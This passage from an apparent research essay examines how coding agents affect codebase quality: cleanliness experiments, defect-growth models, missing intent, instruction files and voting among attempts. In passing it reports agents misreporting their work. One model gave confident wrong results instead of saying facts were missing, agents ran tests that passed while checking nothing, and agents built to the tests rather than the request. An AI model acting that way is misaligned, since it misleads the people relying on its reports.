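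A correlation could miss an effect, so it helps to vary the code while keeping the task the same. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made clean and messy versions of six codebases of roughly 26,000 to 137,000 lines. Both versions of each codebase had the same outward behaviour. To make a clean codebase messy, agents duplicated logic, merged small functions into larger ones and added unused code. To clean a messy one, agents removed duplicates and split up some of the largest functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 attempts.

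The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones, so cleaner code did not raise its pass rate. On the clean versions, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. In the pair with the largest difference in complexity, more than sixfold, the agent used 29% fewer input tokens on the clean version, but the pass rates differed by only 1.3 points.

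The savings came mainly from tasks that involved several parts of a program. On tasks in a single very complex area, the clean version used 1.8% more input tokens. Splitting a large function spreads its logic over more places, so the agent has to open more files. A long function keeps that logic together, which may be part of why erosion does agents so little harm.

Results also varied widely between tasks, with the clean version needing fewer input tokens on 16 of the 27 tasks where the two versions differed and more on the other 11. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, whose product defined what counted as clean, so their finding that cleanliness did not improve success runs against their employer's interest. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 pull requests written by agents, also found that a code-quality score was associated with how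 many tokens agents used for review and repair.

The quality prompts provide similar evidence, since they cut erosion by up to 58% without raising success. The models' effort settings do too. On Snorkel AI's list, Claude Opus 5.5 had an erosion of 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at the highest effort, where it passed slightly fewer checkpoints and cost about four times as much. In both cases, though, something besides the code's structure also changed.

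Pan and colleagues found no disadvantage in building on an agent's code once it passed all earlier tests. They also tested whether six properties of the agent's earlier edit predicted when an agent would fail a task that it could solve from the developers' code. These properties included the edit's excess length, its complexity and the number of other parts that depended on it. None predicted failure, but there were only 36 such failures, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

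So for premise 3, the evidence links later failures to errors left in the code, not to untidiness. A team with limited time would do better to make inherited tests pass than to tidy working code. But the experiments ran for at most eight steps, so they would not show damage that takes hundreds of edits to appear.

Duplication is the most likely source of this delayed damage, because each copy is one more place that a later edit can miss. The four copies of the sorting routine cause no problems until the routine has to change, and benchmark tasks that mostly add features rarely require that kind of change.

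Untidy code can also do harm by making edits harder for people to review. An agent can read a 1,122-line function in seconds, but a reviewer who cannot follow it is more likely to approve an edit without understanding it, and more errors will then get through review. The study of 465 pull requests also cites earlier research in which developers wasted an average of 23% of their working time on technical debt, the extra work caused by earlier shortcuts.

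## When new defects outpace repairs

A codebase full of inherited defects can recover as long as repairs remove defects faster than new ones arrive. Decades before coding agents existed, programmers were already asking when recovery stops being possible. Much of the early evidence came from OS/360, an operating system IBM wrote for its mainframes in the 1960s.

*A model of large program development* (Belady and Lehman, 1976) uses data from 21 releases of OS/360 to support three laws. A program in use keeps changing until replacing it is cheaper. Its disorder grows unless somebody works to reduce it. Its growth is erratic from one release to the next but follows a smooth trend over time.

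As the system grew more disordered, releases required changes to more of it. By Belady and Lehman's fitted curve, programmers had to work on about 14% of the modules (separate pieces of the program) for the first release and about two thirds for the twenty-first. The team's pace stayed at about 11 modules a day, despite better tools and more experience. Only three releases added more than about 400 modules. One needed an unplanned clean-up release, and the other two came late and performed poorly. The system split in two after one of those late releases. Belady and Lehman also concluded that maintainers tended to remove a fault's symptoms and leave its cause, as the second agent did with the shop's refunds.

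Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, drew on an earlier paper of theirs in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He put the chance that fixing a defect introduces another at 20 to 50 percent, though he gave no data for the range. He explained that a defect often looks local but has effects across the system, and that the person repairing it usually didn't write the code. As a program ages, programmers spend more of their effort on flaws that earlier fixes introduced, until fixing "ceases to gain any ground".

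*Software Aging* (Parnas, 1994) reports that in some early systems each correction introduced more than one new error on average, so attempts to reduce failures made them more common. Often the owners could only abandon the product or stop repairing it. Parnas blamed much of such decay on "ignorant surgery", meaning changes by people who don't understand the design. He named no systems and gave no counts, so his report suggests that this can happen but doesn't show how common it is.

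### What one defect costs

Let r be the average number of new defects that a repair adds. A failed repair, which leaves the old defect in place, counts as adding one. As long as r stays below 1, a team that stops adding features and only makes repairs will eventually clear its defects. When r is 1 or more, the codebase has collapsed, and more repair work doesn't reduce the number of defects.

Fixing one defect adds r new ones on average, fixing those adds r², and so on. The total number of repairs is

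1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

One defect takes 1.25 repairs at the low end of Brooks's range, where r is 0.2, and 2 at the high end. It takes 10 repairs at r = 0.9 and 100 at r = 0.99, and at r = 1 or above the repairs never end. A team gets little warning, because the number of repairs stays modest over most of the range of r and then rises steeply.

Belady and Lehman had derived a similar result in working hours. Suppose each hour of work creates F errors and each error takes R hours to repair. Each repair then creates RF new errors, so r = RF, and the program grows at a rate proportional to 1 − RF. If a team makes one error every 20 hours and needs 10 hours to repair it, half of its time goes into repairs. If a repair takes 20 hours, the program stops growing. They also considered a program whose errors arise in proportion to its size. It approaches a maximum size that depends on the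 size of the team. If the team later shrinks, the program may already be too large for it, and errors keep accumulating.

In later measurements of mature operating systems, r was well below 1. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes for post-release bugs in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, 39% were incorrect. Developers who had never edited the affected files before made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

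*An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) counted only fixes that caused another reported regression and found a lower rate of 3.9%, or 60 of 1,542 fixes for Linux regressions. This is probably an underestimate, since somebody had to report the new regression and trace it to the fix. Most of the resulting chains were short, typically two bugs. One chain of three bugs in the graphics code took 290 days to resolve, and its main developer complained of "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix".

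Even if a quarter of fixes fail or add a defect, each defect takes about 1.3 repairs to remove, so these systems were far from collapse. No equally direct measurement exists for agents. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that agents' bug-fix pull requests often introduced duplicated text values and overly complex functions, and less often introduced bugs, though those bugs tended to be severe. If agents repaired defects as reliably as they handled new requests in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, where about 6.5% failed and 2.5% broke something, r would be roughly 0.1.

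### How speed alone can cause collapse

A codebase that starts with a low r can still deteriorate, because new features also add defects and old defects make later edits fail. The following model uses invented figures to show how these effects combine.

A team and its agents accept v edits a week into a codebase with D defects. The escape rate is u = u₀ + kD, where u₀ is the rate in a clean codebase and k is the extra risk from each old defect. Each week, the team repairs a fraction c of the defects. The weekly change in the number of defects is then

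v(u₀ + kD) − cD

The number stops changing when this is zero, which gives

D = v × u₀/(c − vk)

This balance exists only if vk is smaller than c. Otherwise existing defects cause new ones at least as fast as the team can repair them, and the number of defects grows without limit.

Suppose u₀ is 1%, c is 5% and k is 0.0002, so each old defect spoils one edit in 5,000. At 100 edits a week, the codebase settles at about 33 defects. At 200 edits a week, it settles at 200 defects. Doubling the edit rate multiplies the defects by six because the extra defects also raise the escape rate, from 1.7% to 5%. At 300 edits a week, the number of defects never settles, because old defects produce new ones equal to 6% of the total each week while repairs remove only 5%.

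The agent is equally reliable on clean code at all three speeds. A team can therefore lose control of a codebase just by accepting edits faster, even if its checks and agents are as good as before. In this example, the limit is c/k, or 250 edits a week.

The model so far assumes that repairs never go wrong, which means the team could always recover by stopping work on new features. But repairs are edits too, and if they fail or add a defect as often as other edits, r equals u and the weekly reduction is only cD(1 − u).

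| Edits a week | Defects settle at, if repairs never go wrong | Defects settle at, if repairs go wrong as often as other edits | Defects beyond which the total grows without limit, if repairs can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 13 | about 3,900 |
| 100 | 33 | 34 | about 2,900 |
| 200 | 200 | 315 | about 635 |
| 300 | no balance | no balance | any number |

The speed limit falls from 250 to about 200 edits a week, and a tipping point appears. At 200 edits a week, a codebase with 315 defects is stable, but if a few bad weeks pushed it past 635, the number of defects would keep growing even at the normal pace of edits. The team could still stop that growth by pausing new features. At 4,950 defects, r reaches 1 and pausing no longer helps.

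A codebase that starts clean reaches that point in about three years at 300 edits a week and in about six months at 1,000. This fits Zechner's impression that agents greatly speed up a codebase's decline, although the times depend entirely on the invented figures.

The least certain of these figures is k. The experiments on inherited defects show that an old error can spoil later edits to the same feature, but they don't give a value of k for a whole codebase, which depends on how tightly its parts are coupled. In the online shop, a defect in the refund function can't spoil an edit to the product search if the two share nothing. Doubling a codebase by adding unrelated code would roughly halve k, because an average edit would run into half as many of the old defects. If k were zero and repairs mostly worked, faster editing would leave more defects but could never cause collapse. A large codebase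 may also collapse in one heavily coupled part while the rest remains easy to repair.

### Better agents, more defects

In *Superhuman AI coding still makes software worse*, William Angel uses a simpler formula for the number of defects, multiplying the number of changes by the defects per change. This formula gave the figure in the opening example of five AI defects for each human one. An AI that is twice as fast and twice as error-prone as a developer would produce four times as many defects.

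Angel also expects agents to become less reliable as they work. A larger codebase requires more reading before each edit, and Angel suspects that models lose coherence when other models wrote most of the surrounding code. The essay doesn't measure either effect. In the flow model, both would raise the escape rate over time, so defects would get out of control at a lower editing speed.

The flow model predicts the defect totals for Angel's main example, using the same k and c as before and assuming flawless repairs. A developer who makes 10 edits a week with a 10% escape rate ends up with about 21 defects. An agent that makes 100 edits a week with a 5% escape rate ends up with about 167. The agent's total is eight times the developer's, although the agent starts out producing only five times as many defects, because inherited defects add the rest. To hold the total at 21, the team would have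 to repair 26% of its defects each week instead of 5%.

Angel accepts that AI can also fix bugs, but points out that this uses up part of the productivity gain. In this example, holding the total at 21 takes between five and six repairs for every 100 edits, so most of the gain remains unless a repair takes far longer than an ordinary edit.

Angel gives a more serious warning, arguing that if an agent keeps fixing bugs in a loop unattended, the system eventually stops getting closer to being functional and secure. This would mean that r has reached 1 or that the agent has stopped finding the defects that matter. Angel gives no example of this happening. Angel recommends giving agents small tasks with checkable results, under human supervision.

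The assumption that an AI makes half as many errors per change is also uncertain. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes to the changes that introduced the bugs and found that agents' pull requests introduced bugs about as often as human ones, or less often. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that the odds of a verified fix within 30 days of merging were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones in the same projects. This could mean that agents' code has more defects or that people find and fix its defects sooner.

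### If repair speeds up too

Agents can also repair code faster than people can, so c should rise with v. If it rises in exact proportion, so that c = av for some constant a, the speed cancels out of the balance:

D = u₀/(a − k)

If a is 0.0005, which gives the earlier 5% at 100 edits a week, the codebase settles at 33 defects whether it receives 100 or 30,000 edits a week, so faster editing does no harm. Angel's argument and this reply therefore differ mainly on whether repair can keep pace as editing speeds up.

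Agents already do much of the repair work on their own code. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, 69.6% of verified fixes to agents' pull requests came from the agent that wrote the pull request, and half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) describes AI as increasingly promising for refactoring, writing tests and reviewing code.

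In *Artificial Intelligence can Erase Technical Debt*, Sean Goggins describes using AI to remove technical debt from Augur, a program that collects data from GitHub and GitLab. By the end of the first day, Goggins had removed much of the debt and could start evaluating a working system. Goggins credited this partly to knowing Augur's design decisions and which of them had turned out badly, so a team that has never understood its code may not get the same result.

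Nobody can repair a defect until somebody notices it. Belady and Lehman assumed one delay before anyone detects and records an error and another before anyone removes it. Agents mostly shorten the second delay. If noticing a defect takes 19 weeks on average and repairing it takes one, the average defect survives for 20 weeks, which corresponds to the 5% used for c. Even instant repair would raise c only to 5.3%, still too low to keep up with 300 edits a week. Halving the time to notice a defect would raise c to 9.5%, and the codebase would settle at about 85 defects.

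Noticing errors may be hard to speed up. Zechner expects it to depend on people trying the product. In *FeatureArc*, the agents repaired most of the earlier errors they noticed, but they noticed very few. Belady and Lehman also assumed that some errors become detectable only after someone fixes another. For example, a crash at the start of the shop's checkout hides a wrong delivery charge at the end.

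*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor, recommends scaling quality assurance with development speed. A team could require more tests as the number of added lines rises, or run agents only for maintenance. More tests would raise c by exposing defects sooner and lower u₀ by stopping some defects before acceptance. The study did not test whether these measures keep defects under control.

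Repair may not keep pace with new defects automatically. *Strategic Technical Debt* (2026) argues that agents make shortcuts easy to take, so they can produce more of them than anyone examines. It also cites a large study of agents' changes in which a substantial share of the issues they introduced were still in the projects' latest versions. Those issues include poor style as well as bugs, so this share is not an estimate of c, but it shows that faster coding tools don't by themselves get the issues they introduce fixed.

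### A threshold fitted to real projects

Mennillo (2026), in *The AI Quality Paradox*, derives a similar speed limit from a team's ability to check code. Let σ be this ability, on a scale from 0 to 1. New code wears it down at a rate of γv/σ, where v is the speed of development and γ measures how much harm each unit of code does. Quality assurance restores it at a rate of η(1 − σ), where η stands for the effort a team puts into it. The two rates are equal when

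σ(1 − σ) = γv/η

The left side is at most 1/4, so no balance exists if η is below 4γv. The ability to check code then falls to zero. A team that doubles its speed needs at least twice the quality assurance to stay above the threshold.

Mennillo fitted the equations to about 1.6 million file-change records from 27 datasets and seven programming languages. The fitted γ was 0.028 for AI-assisted code and 0.002 for human code, which Mennillo reports as a roughly twelvefold difference. In the fitted model, a team that adopts AI without more quality assurance delivers at 0.85 times its old speed, and adding one dedicated tester raises this to 1.32 times.

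The threshold exists because Mennillo divides by σ, so a team's ability to check code wears down faster the weaker it already is. If the loss were proportional to σ instead, the balance would be at σ = η/(η + γv). A team would then check less well as it sped up, but its checks would not suddenly fail at any speed. To tell the two equations apart, a researcher would need to measure how well teams check code at different speeds.

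Records of file changes can't provide that measurement, because they show when somebody changed a file but not whether a reviewer understood the change or how many defects the review caught. AI-assisted projects may also be younger or faster-growing than the human ones, and people return more often to files in a young project, regardless of who wrote them. The twelvefold difference is therefore weak evidence about checking, and a team shouldn't use 4γv to decide how many testers it needs.

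### Starting again before collapse

Belady and Lehman recognized in their first law that replacing a program can become cheaper than changing it. *Design Docs Are All You Need* (2026) describes the routine replacement of a tool that predicts the performance of machine-learning systems. The tool's developers maintain design documents in ordinary language, and an agent regularly regenerates all the code from them, so compromises from earlier patches don't build up.

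In the flow model, frequent replacement would keep even an unstable codebase usable. At 300 edits a week, a codebase that starts with no defects has about 42 after 13 weeks and just over 200 after a year. A team that replaced the code every 13 weeks would stay far below the 4,950 defects at which repair stops working.

The new code could still have defects, because the agent can make new mistakes each time it rewrites the program. Regenerating the code also discards any repair whose reason isn't in the design documents. If somebody fixes the shop's refunds but never writes down that a refund should return what the customer paid, the next version may go back to calculating refunds from the current discount.

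## Missing intent and documentation

An agent that repairs or rebuilds a program needs to know what the program is for, and this is rarely clear from the code alone. The same code can be written with different intentions, and an edit that is acceptable under one may be wrong under another.

### Three reasons for one line

Suppose the shop's payment function retries a failed payment three times. Too many payments still fail, so the owner considers asking an agent for five retries, or for 15 seconds per retry instead of 10. Whether either edit is safe depends on why the limit is three.

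| Why the limit is three | Five retries | 15 seconds per retry |
|---|---|---|
| The payment provider blocks shops that retry more than three times | Never safe | Safe |
| Each retry can take 10 seconds, and the checkout page waits 30 seconds for them | Safe only if each retry takes at most 6 seconds | Safe only with two retries |
| A programmer picked a number that seemed reasonable | Safe | Safe |

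The code is the same in all three cases, and so is a test that counts the retries. An agent that changes both can't tell whether it is updating a preference or removing a safeguard. The agent could also break the provider's rule without changing the function, by making the checkout call it twice.

### Naur's theory of a program

The computer scientist Peter Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that programmers mainly produce their own understanding of a program, and that code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a theory is the knowledge a person needs to do something, explain it and answer questions about it. Programmers who hold the theory of a program can say which real-world activity each part supports and why the part works as it does. They can also see how a new request resembles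 something the program already does, so their changes fit the design.

Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group of programmers wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it, with full documentation and personal advice from the first. In several major cases, the second group proposed patches that didn't use existing features, even though the documentation discussed them at length. The original programmers spotted the problem instantly and proposed simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

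In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may keep running for years, and its death becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur considered it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and advised a new team to discard the code and solve the problem from scratch.

Naur supports this with two cases and no quantitative data, and the compiler case could also be explained by people reading the documentation badly. His deeper argument is that nobody can write down rules for what makes a new request similar to an old one. This is a stronger objection to relying on documents than to relying on agents, since language models also recognise similarities that nobody has written down as rules.

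### What an agent can reread

An agent that starts each session with an empty conversation keeps no theory of the codebase between sessions. If no person holds one either, the program is dead in Naur's sense. But before every edit, the agent can read the code, its history and its tests in minutes.

Rereading works well for facts that somebody has written down. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked models to update code for new versions of four invented software libraries, with 12 requirements each. In 154 trials without the rules or the code, no model met a single requirement. With both in the prompt, 299 of 300 trials met at least nine of the 12. In another experiment, moving a fact from right next to the task to 128,000 characters away did not affect success.

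When a fact was missing altogether, agents failed exactly the tests that depended on it. Each of eight facts supported four of the 32 tests, and agents failed four more tests for each fact the researchers removed. The failures added up but did not compound. However, the eight parts of the task did not depend on each other, so one gap was unlikely to cause another.

Agents often did not report that facts were missing. With all eight facts missing, Claude Opus reported in all eight trials that it could not proceed. GPT-5 never did and gave a confident but wrong result each time. Across six combinations of model and agent program, agents reported the problem in 17 of 46 trials. If the reason the payment function stops at three retries is undocumented, an agent may change the number without reporting that the reason is missing.

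Much of what a team knows is not in any file. *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, a forum post by a programmer with about 15 years of experience, mentions product decisions made in meetings and modules that everyone avoids because past attempts to change them went badly. The post also gives the best counterargument, that future agents may read a company's tickets, chats and full code history as well as its code. That would recover many of the missing reasons, but not those that nobody wrote down.

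Having all the code does not guarantee understanding, either. *AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked* describes a small trial on 21 bugs from Jenkins, a program of about two million lines that builds and tests other software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 12 bugs from the bug reports alone and 13 when it also received the names of the files to change. One bug it failed to fix let users delete a build that was still running. The agent added a check to one command, but the check belonged in the deletion function that other parts of Jenkins also used. The patch resembles those of Naur's second group, who also had everything they needed to read. Remembering earlier work does not solve the problem, since models that kept their whole conversation did hardly better on chains of bugs.

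### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Margaret-Anne Storey, who coached the student team that could no longer change its own software, builds on Naur in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* and describes three kinds of debt. Technical debt is in the code. Cognitive debt is the loss of a team's shared understanding of how the system works. Intent debt is the lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons that people and agents could consult.

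Cognitive debt is hard to notice, partly because people who accept an AI's output without scrutiny tend to become more confident even when the output is wrong. Storey lists warning signs, such as developers who are reluctant to change the system, changes with surprising results, and newcomers who stay confused despite the documentation. One sign of intent debt is that an agent's solutions are technically correct but miss the point. She advises teams to record their intent when they make a decision, because they can clean up messy code later but may be unable to recover the intent.

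Storey does not measure cognitive debt or intent debt, and measuring either would first require deciding how much understanding a team needs. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its present and future work requires. By that definition, a team that leaves all its edits to agents could understand less of the code and still have less cognitive debt, because its own work requires less understanding. Leaving edits to agents does not reduce intent debt in this way, because the agents also need the reasons behind the code.

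### Specifications

A team can record intent in several places, which differ in what they contain and in how much they help an agent.

| Record | What it contains | Example for the payment function |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The behaviour the program should have | The shop retries failed payments and never charges a customer twice |
| Design rationale | The reasons for a decision | Three retries, because the provider blocks shops that make more |
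| Instruction file | Standing instructions that an agent reads at the start of every session | Never add retries outside the payment function |
| Tests | Checks that a computer can run | A card that always fails gets exactly three retries |

Telling an agent what the result should be has the clearest benefit. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) sorted the descriptions of 381 programming tasks into kinds of information and gave seven models different combinations. On bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate by 8 percentage points. Steps for reproducing the bug and details of the computer's set-up used more tokens without measurable benefit. In 88% of 718 real requests, users didn't state the desired behaviour and described only the problem or the wanted feature, sometimes with a link or a similar detail.

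Fuller specifications can also save computation. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran one model 2,700 times on five tasks. Cutting a full specification to a short user story raised the cost by 29.7% but had no clear effect on success, perhaps because the model already solved four of the tasks at least 98% of the time. Concrete scenarios, which state what should happen in a particular case, were the most useful part of the specification. Without them the agent needed 7% more turns, while removing the general success criteria made no measurable difference.

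Different kinds of missing information have different effects. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents' task completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points when the goal was incomplete or ambiguous, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Agents used about 67,000 more tokens per task when the background information had gaps, and they violated constraints more often when the constraints had gaps.

An agent designed around specifications costs more to run. *CodeSpec* (2026), a system that works from executable specifications, had a pass rate of 49.9% on a benchmark of new features, compared with 43.4% for a simpler agent with the same model, but it cost 16 cents per task instead of 9. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the specifications may not explain the whole gain.

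People also have to write and review these documents. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners and an analysis of online discussions and 266 active projects. Practitioners reported more reliable agents but also more time spent on planning and review, which takes up already scarce human attention. Many also put implementation details into their specifications, which may help the agent today but go out of date sooner than a statement of the program's purpose.

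### Design rationale

Kim and colleagues again provide the most direct evidence on the value of recorded reasons. Telling the agent why a user wanted a new feature raised success by up to 7 points. But someone repairing the payment function would need to know the reason for an old design decision, which is different from the reason for a request.

Many teams keep architecture decision records, short documents that state a choice, its context and its consequences. *Lore* (2026) points out that these cover large choices, such as which database to use, but not why a particular module retries as it does. Small decisions like that are far more numerous and more often lost. *Lore* proposes storing the reason for each edit in the message that accompanies it. The reason then stays attached to the change it explains, though a later edit can make it obsolete.

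### Instruction files

Coding agents read instruction files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md to learn how to build and test a project and which conventions to follow. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) cites estimates that 5% of mature projects and 21.7% of projects that use agents have these files.

Instruction files for agents, such as AGENTS.md, do little for the success rate. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from less familiar ones. Files written by developers raised success by 2.4%, which could be chance, and increased costs by up to 19%. Files written by the agents themselves lowered success by 0.5% to 2%, which could also be chance, and increased costs by 20% to 23%. Agents followed the instructions, and ran more tests and read more files as a result. Overviews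 of the codebase did not help them find the relevant files sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no benefit for newer models either. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 runs without a context file and 25 with one, and Codex passed 30 of 51 without and 29 with. An experiment of this size would often miss even a large effect. Khatri also examined the near misses and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not facts about the project. The file did save time in a project where it warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the suite less often there and finished about 23% sooner.

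Other results are more favourable. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which agents worked faster with an instruction file, and another in which agents resolved more tasks after researchers refined the file through trial bug fixes.

Success rates also don't measure what these files do best, which is getting agents to follow a project's conventions. Mohammadi and colleagues counted how often agents chose the better of two ways to write something, such as storing money in whole cents. Agents chose the better way every time when they had a written standard that matched the code, but 33% of the time when they had only the code as a guide. Code written either way might pass a benchmark's tests, but an agent that ignores the convention leaves the codebase with two ways of storing money. Agents in the earlier experiment copied existing patterns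 almost without exception, but their prompt told them to follow the project's conventions.

### Tests as a record of intent

A test is the only one of these records that a computer can enforce. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives an example close to the shop's problem. The specification requires that a refund happen exactly once, no matter how often the request is retried. The matching test sends the same request twice and checks that the accounts show only one refund. If a later agent breaks the rule, the test fails even if the agent never read the specification.

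Agents are not yet good at writing such tests. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), they wrote complete test suites for 165 applications from descriptions alone. On average, 88% of the tests were valid, but the best agent's suites caught only 55% of the planted faults. The same agents also built programs from these descriptions, and the programs passed up to 93% of the reference tests, so the agents understood the requirements much better than they tested them.

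A written specification helps somewhat. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), an agent that worked from specifications of behaviour detected 41.1% of real bugs in one attempt, compared with 36.9% for an agent without them. Running more tests does not replace a specification. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), agents ran their own new tests more often on the problems they failed to solve, probably because those problems were harder.

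Tests also record only the intent that they check. *Building to the Test* (2026) had agents rebuild a data table as a reusable library, but the tests covered only a demonstration page. It concludes that agents deliver what users check rather than what they requested. Tests also don't record the reason for the behavior they expect. A test that expects three retries looks the same whether the number comes from a provider's rule or an arbitrary preference, so an agent changing the number may treat the test as obsolete in either case.

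### When records go out of date

Documents often stay the same when the code changes. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company codebases in which 73.8% of the files that configure AI tools had never changed after their first version. In another study they cite, a checker flagged instruction files in 23% of 356 public projects for referring to code that no longer existed.

Outdated instructions sometimes only waste work. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested three from real projects. In pyflow, a tool for analysing programs, the instruction file gave the old location of a test folder that had moved. Agents used that location in 78 of 80 runs. The test command found no tests there, but agents often ran it in a way that still reported success. As a result, the first check of a bug fix tested nothing in 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs. The agents almost always fixed the bug anyway, but Sonnet needed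 about two more tool calls than with a corrected file. No agent repaired the file, so the next one would have the same problem.

An outdated rule about how to write code does more damage, because nothing fails when an agent follows it. The agents tested by Mohammadi and colleagues never chose the better way when a standard demanded the worse one, so a wrong standard was worse than none. Deleting the outdated test command didn't reduce Sonnet's work, since it then had to work out how to run the tests, but correcting the command did help.

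In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code pointed out the conflict between file and code in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Xu and Wu explain that the agent receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that text hidden in a web page or a file cannot take control of an agent.

Xu and Wu's added sentence, which gives existing code priority, fixes this only when the code is right. In all their projects, the file was the outdated source. If the shop's records required refunding the price paid but the code recalculated the price, an agent following the same sentence would keep the bug.

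Missing documentation updates may also be a sign of bugs. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that when agents changed code without updating its documentation, the same file was more likely to be fixed later and much less likely to receive documentation. The missing documentation may not have caused the bugs, since a rushed edit can be both careless and undocumented. *Codified Context* (2026) describes one project where outdated documents misled agents at least twice. Its partial remedy is a small program that warns the agent at the start of a session if code has changed but its specification has not.

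### When agents write the records

Agents could keep documentation current with little effort, but they can record only the information they have. An agent that reads the payment function can correctly write that it retries three times. If the agent adds a reason, it has to guess, and later agents may treat the guess as a rule. In the focus group for *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), architects let AI draft decision records but insisted on human judgment for the reasons.

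Storey warns that generated explanations can also give a team only the appearance of understanding. In her prototype in *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026), people write the explanation and verify the links that AI suggests between user needs, decisions, code and tests. The AI also flags links that may be out of date.

### Recorded intent that agents still miss

Agents often fail even when the intent is recorded. This was the case in 34 of the 60 failures that a researcher checked for *FeatureArc*, so better records would not have prevented those 34. Agents there also left out functions that the hidden tests needed, even though about three quarters of the missing names appeared in the current description or an earlier one.

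The 60 cases can't show how often intent is missing in practice, because the researchers chose them in a way that favours misreadings and wrote the descriptions to include what an agent would need. Descriptions in real projects may lack that information, and the short requests that Kim and colleagues collected suggest that users often leave their intent unstated.

Premise 5 is therefore right that whoever repairs code often doesn't know what it was meant to do, but documenting that intent solves only part of the problem. Even if the shop recorded that a refund returns what the customer paid, an agent could overlook it. A test that simulates buying a coat, changing the discount and then returning the coat would catch the mistake, but only someone who already knew the rule would think to write it.

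## Whether more tokens can offset the errors

More tokens cannot recover a rule that nobody wrote down. But many errors have other causes, and tokens cost less than people's time, so a team might have agents think longer, try again, vote, test, review and clean up until few errors remain. Depending on the method, the extra tokens affect the per-edit error rate e, the detection rate d or the speed of repair.

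| Use of extra tokens | What it improves | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning before an edit | Lowers e | The agent may reason at length from a wrong assumption |
| Several attempts, keeping the best | Lowers e | Something has to recognise the best attempt |
| Voting among attempts | Lowers e | Attempts can share an error |
| More tests | Raises d | The tests can contain the same misreading as the code |
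| A separate reviewing agent | Raises d | It misses faults and rejects sound edits |
| Scheduled clean-up | Speeds repair | Agents repair only what they notice |
| Machine-checked proof | Raises d to nearly 1 for specified behaviour | The specification can be wrong |

Evidence from growing codebases that longer reasoning helps is weak. Claude Opus 5.5 gained nothing from its highest effort setting on Snorkel AI's list, and *SWE-Milestone* found no consistent gain from extra iterations.

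Trying again helps. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models eight attempts at each series of 20 requests. A single attempt produced a fully working codebase 51% of the time, and at least one of the eight did so 71% of the time. If the attempts were independent and every series equally hard, at least one of the eight would succeed 99.7% of the time. The actual rate is lower because a model tends to fail the same difficult requests repeatedly. A team without hidden tests couldn't achieve even the 71%, because it can't tell which of its eight codebases works.

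### Three attempts and a vote

Voting is a way to choose without knowing the right answer. Suppose three agents attempt the same edit, each errs 10% of the time, and the majority's version goes into the codebase. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two attempts are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or when all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

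Suppose three agents attempt each edit and the majority answer is used, which takes three times the tokens. Even in the pessimistic case, where all wrong attempts give the same answer, the chance of at least one error reaches 50% after about 24 edits instead of 7. But voting helps only if each attempt is right more than half the time. If each agent gets an edit wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

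The idea is older than most software. In lectures in 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts, by running several copies of a part and passing on the majority's output. He assumed that the voter could fail too. With three copies that err 10% of the time and a voter that errs 1% of the time, the chance of a wrong output is

0.028 × 0.99 + 0.972 × 0.01 = 3.7%

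More copies bring this down towards 1% but never below it, because the output can't be more reliable than the voter.

### Mistakes that every version makes

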